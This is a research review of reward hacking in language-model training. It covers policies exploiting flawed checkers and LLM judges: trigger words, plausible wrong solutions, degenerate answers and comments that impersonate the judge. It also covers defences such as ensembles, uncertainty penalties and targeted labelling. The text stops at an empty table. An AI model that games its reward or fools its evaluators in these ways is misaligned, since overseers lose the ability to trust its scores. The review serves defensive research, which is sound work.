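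The two keywords had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of output. Outputs with "Certainly" mostly contained ordinary, correct reasoning. Outputs with "python" contained code-like text and an invented result, so rewarding the word taught the policy to stop doing the arithmetic. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs with the trigger would have under a correct checker. In their tests, common triggers caused collapse when their conditional advantage was negative and a plateau when it was positive. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

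The checker's error rate before training was a poor predictor of the policy's final accuracy. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, the checker made fewer errors at the start, but the policy ended up less accurate, probably because the errors now pushed the policy's answers in one direction.

A correct checker can limit the damage even if developers use it only part of the time. Using it once every ten steps meant that training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing the collapse took a correct check every second step, and the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

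A policy doesn't learn to exploit every systematic reward error. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi trained policies to write code, using weak tests that accepted some incorrect programs as the reward. They report that these errors inflated the training reward without changing held-out accuracy. The share of false positives didn't grow in any of the three model families, and in one it shrank. The errors were concentrated on particular tasks. A bug that happens to pass one task's tests earns no reward on most others, so there may have been no general exploit for the policy to learn.

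### Small policies against frozen judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how policies respond to judge errors that nobody deliberately introduced. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first trained on 2,000 examples to learn the format of GSM8K solutions. The judges were Qwen, Llama and OLMo-2 models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge was given the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The reward came from the probabilities the judge assigned to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether the final answer was correct.

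Wang trained 12 combinations of policy and judge with GRPO, using two to four seeds for each. The judges were frozen, and there was no KL penalty. During training, Wang checked the policy's answers to 200 held-out problems, generated with greedy decoding.

Judges accepted more of these answers in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded acceptance, but accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points on average, and it fell under the weaker judges. The table shows the results for the smaller policy, whose accuracy started at 0.33. AUC, measured before training, is the chance that a judge scores a random correct answer higher than a random wrong one.

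| Judge | AUC | Share of answers accepted | Accuracy at step 150 | Depth of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 0.57 → 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 0.60 → 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
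| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 0.59 → 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.85 |

The last column shows how much of the room for additional false positives the policy used. If $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts at the start and $F$ the share in steps 101 to 150, the depth is

$$\frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}$$

For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share rose from 0.265 to 0.86, which gives a depth of about 0.8.

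Most of the wrong answers that fooled a judge looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the strongest judge accepted the answer with a calibrated score of 0.82. Among 220 such answers that Wang classified, the first mistake was a wrong plan in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. In most combinations, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were shorter than those that didn't, and the policies hadn't learned to write longer answers.

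To test whether the judges had caused the lack of progress, Wang repeated the training with correct rewards and evaluated the policies on 500 held-out problems. The larger policy gained 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges had prevented it from improving. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points (95% interval −1.5 to 5.9), so its flat accuracy under the best judge could reflect the limits of a small model and a short run. Those limits do not explain its steep losses under the weakest judges, because its accuracy hardly changed when the rewards were correct.

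The policies' sampled answers during training looked better. Their accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, for example from 0.24 to 0.39 with the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge. In the four rising combinations that Wang examined, most of the increase came from the policy choosing its most probable answers more often, and those answers had barely improved. Training with correct rewards had the same effect early on, so this isn't in itself a sign of exploitation.

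### Judge quality or the gap between judge and policy

Policies tended to exploit judges with a higher AUC less deeply. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and depth of exploitation was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Within each family, the policy exploited the larger judge less deeply, but size mattered less across families, where the three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. A judge much larger than its policy is not necessarily safe from exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, about 15 times the size of its policy, stayed accurate for 100 steps, but the OLMo-2 judge with a depth of 0.85 was larger than its policy by a similar factor.

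On another account, exploitation depends on how capable the judge is compared with the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, write that exploitation "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics against a frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The policy was slightly less accurate than the judge at first but soon overtook it. Its accuracy peaked early and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. Averaging eight judge votes for each reward didn't prevent this, because the policy was exploiting systematic errors, for example by inserting comments that impersonated the judge.

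Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The policy then exploited it faster. This result fits both accounts, because weakening the judge also widens the gap between it and the policy.

To distinguish between the two accounts, Wang compared combinations for which their predictions differ. The gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's starting accuracy, so a larger gap means the judge is further ahead of the policy. If the gap determines how quickly exploitation develops, a larger gap should delay exploitation, or at least not speed it up.

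| Policy and judge | Judge's AUC | Gap | Steps to a depth of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.844 | 2.40 | 26 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 7B judge | 0.873 | 1.49 | 90 |
| 0.5B policy, Qwen2.5 1.5B judge | 0.740 | 1.76 | 19 |
| 1.5B policy, Qwen2.5 3B judge | 0.808 | 0.99 | 37 |

In the first pair of rows, the judge with the larger lead over its policy lasted less than a third as long as the other judge. In the second pair, the judge with the larger lead also lasted less time. In both pairs, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer.

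The twelve combinations of judge and policy still don't settle whether the gap or the judge's AUC better explains exploitation. Wang used only two policies, so the gap is the log-odds of the judge's AUC minus one of two constants, and the two explanations overlap heavily. The depth of exploitation correlated at −0.30 with the gap and −0.69 with AUC, but the 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The corresponding interval for the speed of exploitation also reaches zero. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if combinations that share a judge or a policy were independent.

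The experiment also hardly covers the case that concerns Kenton and colleagues, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy. It solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, close to the policy's 61%, and it came from a different model family. A better test would pair several policies, some far more capable than the judges, with the same set of judges.

### Predicting the first pattern a policy exploits

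Some judges also accept short degenerate answers that contain no mathematical work. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked which of these a policy will exploit first. A policy can learn such a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{rate at which the policy produces the pattern} \times \text{rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it}$$

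The expected number of rewarded examples of a pattern per training step is the rate at which the pattern appears in the policy's answers, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it and by the 256 answers in each step. Both rates can be measured before training. The researchers tried 14 patterns on 471 problems to measure how often each judge accepted them, and sampled 4,000 answers for each starting policy and difficulty level to measure how often the patterns appeared.

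The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these answers on its own (19 of 174,760 sampled responses). Lyu and colleagues therefore seeded them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with degenerate ones. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated between runs. In total, degenerate answers replaced about a quarter of the examples, far more than most real training data would contain.

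The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps with seven judges, which compared each answer with the correct one. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited once wrongly accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive tests. Exploitation occurred in 12 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. The pattern with the highest false-positive rate came first in only 6, and the pattern that the policy produced most often in only 2.

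Two smaller runs show why neither rate is enough by itself. Both used the same judge, and each started from a policy seeded with only two patterns, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples.

| Run | Pattern | Policy's rate | Judge's false-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | First exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2.13% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 1 | B | 0.59% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
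| 2 | B | 1.40% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes, at step 60 |
| 2 | C | 1.87% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

In the first run, the policy exploited the other pattern first because it rarely produced pattern B, although the judge accepted B more often. In the second run, the policy exploited B first, although it produced the competing pattern more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs of this kind, and in three of four runs in which a program rejected one pattern, as a developer might after discovering it.

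Exposure predicts how exploitation starts but not how it develops. When Lyu and colleagues repeated the first run with another seed, the policy exploited A first and then switched to B. Once most answers in a group follow A, the average acceptance rate is close to A's 61%. An answer that follows B, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, then has a positive expected advantage, as long as the policy still produces such answers occasionally. In the run shown in the table, B had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so the policy kept exploiting A.

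Accuracy on the policy's normal responses was a misleading guide to which judge it would exploit. A judge fine-tuned for checking answers was right on 97.9% of a balanced set of these responses, while its base model was right on 93.3%. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base model in only one. This is consistent with Wang's finding that better judges were exploited less, because Wang's policies exploited ordinary wrong solutions, the kind of answer on which AUC is measured. Degenerate answers hardly appear in a sample of normal responses, so accuracy on that sample gives little information about how a judge will score them.

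In the three control runs without seeding, the policy exploited no pattern within 300 steps. Even if a judge had accepted every natural example, the policy would have earned fewer than 0.03 such rewards per step, about one-seventieth of the lowest rate at which Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation. Their experiments therefore don't show that policies usually find exploitable answers without seeding. A longer run, a larger policy or contaminated training data could change this result.

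Wang's policies needed no seeding, perhaps because they had enough exposure to the judge's errors. At the start of training, about 76% of the smaller policy's sampled answers were wrong, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the wrong ones at Wang's threshold, or about 13 of the 64 answers in each step. These false positives don't all share one pattern, so the figure isn't directly comparable with exposure in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, but the policy had many examples to learn from at once. An audit of known degenerate answers would have missed them. To find such errors, developers need to compare the judge's verdicts with correct labels on samples of the policy's normal answers.

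### Why hard problems favour exploitation

Lyu and colleagues trained their policies on two sets of problems. The original model had solved the hard ones once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. The policy exploited a pattern in 7 of the 12 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 matched runs on easy problems.

The way GRPO calculates advantages offers an explanation. Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group. With rewards of 0 and 1, each accepted answer has an advantage of

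$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The 7 appears because this version of GRPO calculates the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size.

| Answers accepted, out of 8 | Advantage of an accepted answer | Advantage of a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 0.5 | −1.6 |

On a hard problem, a degenerate answer may be the only one in its group that the judge accepts. Its advantage is then 2.5, about five times as large as when the judge accepts six answers. Failed attempts also receive only a small penalty on hard problems, because most of the other answers fail too.

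The average effect can change sign. If a judge accepts a pattern with probability $f$ and accepts a share $q$ of answers overall, the pattern's expected advantage is roughly $(f-q)/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. If $f$ is 61%, the expected advantage is about +1.0 on hard problems, where the judge accepts about 21% of answers. On easy problems, where it accepts about 64%, the expected advantage is −0.1, so training slightly discourages the pattern. The product of this expected advantage and the rate at which the policy produces the pattern separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did. This was mainly because the product ranked the patterns on easy problems lower.

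The judges accepted 14.7% of degenerate answers in both sets during the first ten steps, so they weren't easier to fool on hard problems. The two sets came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would shrink the difference but not remove it. At the acceptance rates in these runs, an accepted answer would still have an advantage of about 0.8 on hard problems and between 0.3 and 0.4 on easy ones.

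## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An answer that exploits one reward model's errors may not exploit another's. Developers can therefore score each output with an ensemble, a group of reward models or judges whose scores they combine into one. They can also estimate how uncertain a score is and lower it when the uncertainty is high. Both defences work only when errors show up as disagreement between evaluators or as a high uncertainty estimate, and an error that every evaluator shares may produce neither.

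### Rules for combining scores

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same question.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 8, 8, 8, 8, 3 | 6, 7, 6, 7, 6 |
| Mean | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Median | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Minimum | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.9 |

The mean and the median rank answer 1 higher, while the other two rules rank answer 2 higher. The right choice depends on whether the four high scores or the one low score is wrong. The mean works best when errors are independent and similar in size, so that they tend to cancel. The median is reliable even when some scores are very wrong, as long as they come from a minority of the models. The minimum relies on at least one model not overrating the answer, and one unfairly low score can cause a good answer to be rejected. Subtracting the standard deviation penalises disagreement as a sign of overrating,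 although models also disagree when some of them underrate an answer. Every rule except the mean also requires the models' scores to share the same offset, which Bradley–Terry training does not ensure.

### What ensembles achieved in experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that ensembles largely prevented overoptimisation. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions. In one version of the data, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five reward models, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The models in an ensemble started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning.

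The researchers tested three ways to combine the ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles raised the final gold score above that of the average single reward model by up to about 30% with exact labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the minimum and the variance-penalised mean did not. In reinforcement learning, these two rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final gold score.

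Eisenstein and colleagues used their 25 reward models per task to build ensembles of five whose members differed in either their fine-tuning seeds or their pretraining seeds. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen output to one from the starting policy, using the mean of the largest models' scores.

| | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pretraining seeds |
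|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue replies, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, though the cautious rules did slightly better for summaries when the reward models were small. In reinforcement learning, ensembles helped but did not always stop quality from falling. When the researchers weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 in summary training, the average score the larger model gave to policies trained on a single small reward model fell from −0.40 to −1.78. With an ensemble of small models from different pretraining runs, it fell from −0.37 to −0.82. With the largest reward models, the score rose in both cases.

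Some faults appeared even when the scores looked good. About 8% of the replies in the dialogue data were lists, but a policy trained against an ensemble wrote lists about half the time. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the post. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter news summaries and left out numbers. Policies trained against individual members of the ensemble changed in the same ways, so the members had all learned to reward these features.

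The data probably explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If that model scored long answers higher, length counted as quality, so a bias in the labels could never appear as an error. The labels they reversed were chosen at random, so the reversals did not favour any style. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, in which raters slightly favoured longer summaries, and then checked what the policies wrote. Ensemble design can't explain Coste and colleagues' more favourable result, because they varied only the fine-tuning seeds, which produced the weaker kind of ensemble in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. Training length may also matter, since Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps and Coste and colleagues for 3,000.

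Even Eisenstein and colleagues' scores may be too favourable to ensembles, because the larger reward model that produced them was trained on the same preference data. Scores from a separate language model not trained on this data showed a greater loss of quality during reinforcement learning.

### The limit set by shared errors

Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the errors that differ between them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard variance formula to show how much remains. Suppose each of $J$ evaluators makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $J$ variances and $J(J-1)$ covariances, divided by $J^2$:

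$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the mean score is $\sigma^2(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.6\sigma^2$. Averaging $1/0.6$, or about 1.7, independent evaluators would give the same variance. For $J$ evaluators with pairwise correlation $\rho$, the effective number is $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$.

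| Evaluators | Effective number, ρ = 0 | Effective number, ρ = 0.5 | Effective number, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.7 | 1.09 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.9 | 1.10 |

The variance can't fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, however many members the ensemble has. The remainder is common-mode error, which all members share. Using evaluators from different companies doesn't guarantee a low correlation. Afrin and Shihab cite a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families were worth about two independent votes.

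An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring by the number of members. WARM (Ramé and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by averaging the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single model. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, note that the merged model no longer provides a spread of scores from which to estimate uncertainty. WARM has also averaged only models that share a pretraining run, so it does not remove the errors they inherit from that run.

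### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Disagreement measures exactly the part of the error that averaging reduces. Suppose each evaluator's error is $e_j = c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all and the $u_j$ are independent. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the scores from their mean. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

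The common error $c$ does not appear in the formula for disagreement. In the example with five evaluators, $c$ and $u$ each have variance $0.5\sigma^2$, so the average disagreement is $0.4\sigma^2$, and it would be the same if $c$ were ten times as variable.

More data of the same kind would not help. If five evaluators all score an answer 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 5 with every evaluator overrating it by 3. More generally, Afrin and Shihab state that adding any function $h(x,y)$ of the input and output to the true quality, and subtracting it from every evaluator's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. Distinguishing these cases therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

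That evidence may be noisy. Suppose a check gives $q + \eta$ instead of the true quality $q$, where $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$. Measuring the evaluators' errors against this check subtracts the same $\eta$ from each one, so the noise looks like an error that the evaluators share. In the running example with $\sigma^2 = 1$, a check with a noise variance of 0.4 would raise the apparent variance of the ensemble's error from 0.6 to 1.0 and lower the apparent effective number from 1.7 to 1.4.

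Two independent checks solve this problem. If a developer measures the evaluators' errors against each check, the covariance between the two sets of measurements reflects those errors but not the checks' noise, which is unrelated between the two. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, one check with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two checks gave 0.623. But independent checks are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families as possible checks, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

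### How the remaining error grows with search

Best-of-n gives an optimiser more chances to find an output that the whole ensemble overrates. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, with variance $v$ for the ensemble's average, the expected overstatement for the best-scoring of $K$ outputs satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} - \text{quality}] \;\le\; \bar b(x) + \sqrt{2v\log K}$$

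where $\bar b(x)$ is the average offset for the input. The proof bounds the exponential of the largest error by the sum of all the exponentials, as in the earlier bound on the gain from a limited number of comparisons. The expected regret, or lost quality, is at most $2\sqrt{2v\log K}$, with no offset term.

With $\sigma = 1$ and no offset, the bound on overstatement for 16 outputs is 2.35 for one evaluator and 1.82 for the five correlated ones. For 256 outputs, the bounds are 3.33 and 2.58. The ensemble's bound reaches 2.35 at about 100 outputs, so adding four evaluators allows a search about six times as large for the same bound. These are upper limits, and actual errors may grow more slowly. They also assume that the outputs' errors stay within the same limits as the search proceeds, which is doubtful when a policy trains on the scores.

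Afrin and Shihab tested these ideas on reward models from three families. In one audit, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 320 GSM8K problems, and five reward models scored them. On the 120 test problems, the full ensemble picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). No other way of combining the scores was reliably better than the mean. The audit had little power to detect such differences because the language model solved only 3% of problems on a single attempt, and 59% of the problems had no correct solution to pick.

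In an earlier audit of answers from two language models, an ensemble of four reward models had an effective size of about 1.5. Compared with a single reward model, the ensemble reduced the overstatement among 32 candidates from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. Regret fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second. The audit used another reward model as its check, and noise in that model may have made the four look more alike than they were.

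### Penalties as a limited adversary

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are cases of one formula. Imagine an adversary who may shift weight between the ensemble's scores to make their average as low as possible, but who pays $t$ for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r = -t\,\log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-r_j/t}\right)$$

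When $t$ is very large, the adversary can't afford to move, and the result is the mean. When $t$ approaches zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. In between, the result is roughly the mean minus the variance divided by $2t$, and exactly that if the scores follow a normal distribution. For answer 1 in the earlier example, with scores of 8, 8, 8, 8 and 3, the formula gives:

| $t$ | Exact result | Mean minus variance/(2$t$) |
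|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 3.4 | −1.0 |

In the last row, the variance penalty pushes the result below every model's score. The variance estimate is also rough, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five reward models.

Hahami and colleagues suggest setting $t$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty on the policy, so that developers have one fewer setting to tune. With the KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, this would mean multiplying the variance by 50. Coste and colleagues multiplied the variance by 0.1 in the reinforcement learning runs where they tracked disagreement. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that $t$ and the KL weight need not be equal, and their paper contains no training experiments.

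### Estimating uncertainty from one reward model

Two methods keep the adversary but use a single reward model instead of an ensemble. A reward model's score is a weighted sum $w \cdot z$, where $z$ is the network's final representation of the prompt and response, and $w$ contains the scoring head's weights. Both methods are based on how the score would change if $w$ were slightly different.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, introduced the earlier of the two, ADVPO. It measures how unfamiliar an output is compared with the preference data:

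$$U = b\sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i z_i z_i^\top$$

The sum runs over all the responses in the preference data, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $b$ sets the width of the confidence range. Suppose $z$ has two features and $M$ is diagonal, with entries of 100 for the common feature and 1 for the rare one. An output with one unit of the common feature has an uncertainty of $0.1b$, compared with $b$ for an output with one unit of the rare feature.

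Training then works as follows:

1. Compute $M^{-1}$ once from the preference data.
2. Sample outputs from the policy and find $g$, the difference between their average representation and that of a set of acceptable reference answers.
3. Within the confidence range for $w$, find the weights that most reduce the policy's lead over the reference answers. The lead falls from $w\cdot g$ to $w\cdot g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$.
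4. Update the policy with these pessimistic weights and a KL penalty, and repeat from step 2.

ADVPO penalises the policy's average output instead of each output, which makes it less pessimistic. Its error bound assumes an infinitely wide network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that such methods account for the limited number of comparisons but not for errors in the pretrained representation.

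Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a separate adversary for each output. Their method, SignCert-PO, builds on a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation. SignCert-PO calculates the smallest change to $w$ that would reverse the sign of an output's advantage $A_j$, and with it the direction of the update:

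$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert}$$

where $\bar z$ is the group's average representation. It then multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. Suppose two outputs lie at a distance of 2 from the group's average and have advantages of 1.0 and 0.2. Their values of $\Delta_j$ are 0.5 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the advantages become 0.6 and −0.2, so training now makes the second output less likely. The method sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of each batch is reversed in this way, 40% in one set of experiments.

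Ono and colleagues compared several methods by how often a gold model preferred the policy's answers to reference answers. BSPO, one of the baselines, changes how the reward model is trained.

| Method | Pythia 1B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | Qwen2.5 3B, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
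| No uncertainty penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Variance penalty, three models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| ADVPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO did best in five of the six settings, although its lead was small for the larger models, where several baselines had only one run. It also added almost no training time. With the smallest policy, a training step took 7.5 seconds with or without it, compared with 10.9 seconds for ADVPO. Its advantage shrank when the reward model had more preference data, and with a KL weight of 0.001 it didn't prevent the gold score from collapsing.

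The ensemble's poor results on summaries conflict with those of Coste and colleagues. Ono and colleagues used three smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable, and Coste and colleagues found that three members did noticeably worse than four. Size alone doesn't explain the result for Pythia 1B, because larger reward models didn't help there either. Ono and colleagues also chose every method's settings by the gold model's win rate, which a developer without a gold model can't do.

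### Whether uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong

All these penalties assume that uncertain scores are more likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this assumption in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* and found only weak support. They trained ensembles on comparisons between pairs of summaries, giving each member its own random sample of the data and a new scoring head. They drew the training labels from the predictions of an oracle, a reward model trained on the full human dataset, so that they would know the right answers. They compared the members' disagreement about each pair with the ensemble's error on it.

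The highest rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.36. If the two followed a joint normal distribution, a pair with above-average disagreement would have an above-average error only about 62% of the time. The ensemble's predicted probabilities were well calibrated overall, but its disagreement was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong. Using disagreement to choose which pairs to label worked no better than choosing at random. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model, and a later comparison of seeds by Eisenstein and colleagues supported this.

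These tests used ordinary summaries, but penalties matter most on the unusual outputs that optimisation produces. The evidence on those outputs is more favourable but incomplete. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label runs, disagreement rose about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20% with a variance penalty. The penalty also gave better gold scores. Ono and colleagues found that the proxy and gold models agreed more often on the sign of an advantage when $\Delta_j$ was large. However, $\Delta_j$ grows with the size of the advantage, and larger advantages are already more likely to have the right sign, so this result doesn't show how much the uncertainty estimate adds.

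Both of those studies labelled the training data with a gold model, so their reward models had little opportunity to learn shared biases from human labels. When Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels, the members of their ensembles all rewarded lists and long summaries. The researchers suggest that ensemble members tend to score borderline cases differently but can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction on outputs far from the training data. Uncertainty penalties are therefore most useful against errors from small or noisy datasets, and offer little protection against a preference that the whole ensemble has learned.

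Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge has the same weakness, because the judge never receives the cases that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a method of this kind by Zhenghao Xu and colleagues (2025), in which a cheap reward model handles most comparisons and a more capable language model handles the uncertain ones. This costs less than using the stronger judge every time.

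### Choosing which outputs to label

Dandapanthula and colleagues use envelope sampling, which chooses outputs for experts to label rather than penalising uncertain scores. Developers then use the labels to correct the judge before the final training. Because the labels come from outside, they can reveal errors that a whole ensemble would share.

Labelling typical outputs of the starting policy often misses the important errors, because the outputs that a judge overrates may be rare until training makes them common. Envelope sampling therefore starts from a policy trained against the uncorrected judge. Let $s$ be an output's probability under that policy. If the judge may have underrated the output by up to $S$ compared with the alternatives, then training on the true reward with a KL weight of $\beta$ could raise its probability to

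$$\frac{s\,e^{S/\beta}}{1 - s + s\,e^{S/\beta}}$$

The method draws outputs for labelling in proportion to this upper limit. A further assumption about the typical size of the judge's errors lowers $S$ for outputs of intermediate probability. Suppose a trained policy gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10%, and $e^{S/\beta}$ is 20. The upper limits are then 99% and 69%, so the method draws the first answer 59% of the time and the second 41%.

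For long texts, the whole procedure has four steps:

1. Train a copy of the policy against the current judge.
2. Sample outputs from this copy, and accept each with a probability that is higher for rarer outputs.
3. Have experts label the accepted outputs, and use the labels to correct the judge.
4. Train the original policy against the corrected judge.

Almost every long text has a tiny probability, so unless $S/\beta$ is very large, nearly all long texts receive the same maximum weight, and the method is close to labelling ordinary samples from the trained copy. Dandapanthula and colleagues report that the reweighting matters when a judge overrates several kinds of bad output by different amounts.

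One of their tests used a problem small enough to calculate exactly. After a user expressed a wrong belief, a language model chose between the correct answer and the user's. It was wrong 3.1% of the time, but training against a judge that rewarded agreement would have raised this to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the starting policy's answers, the error rate after training was still above 33%, compared with 2.1% when the same number of labels came from envelope sampling. The correction in this test applied only to the exact answers that were labelled, so finding the wrong answers mattered more than it would with a judge that generalises from examples.

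In a more realistic test, a small language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge gave high scores to notes with invented vital signs. Another language model rewrote the judge's criteria after seeing eight labelled notes, and the small model then trained against the revised criteria. The table shows averages over three seeds.

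| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
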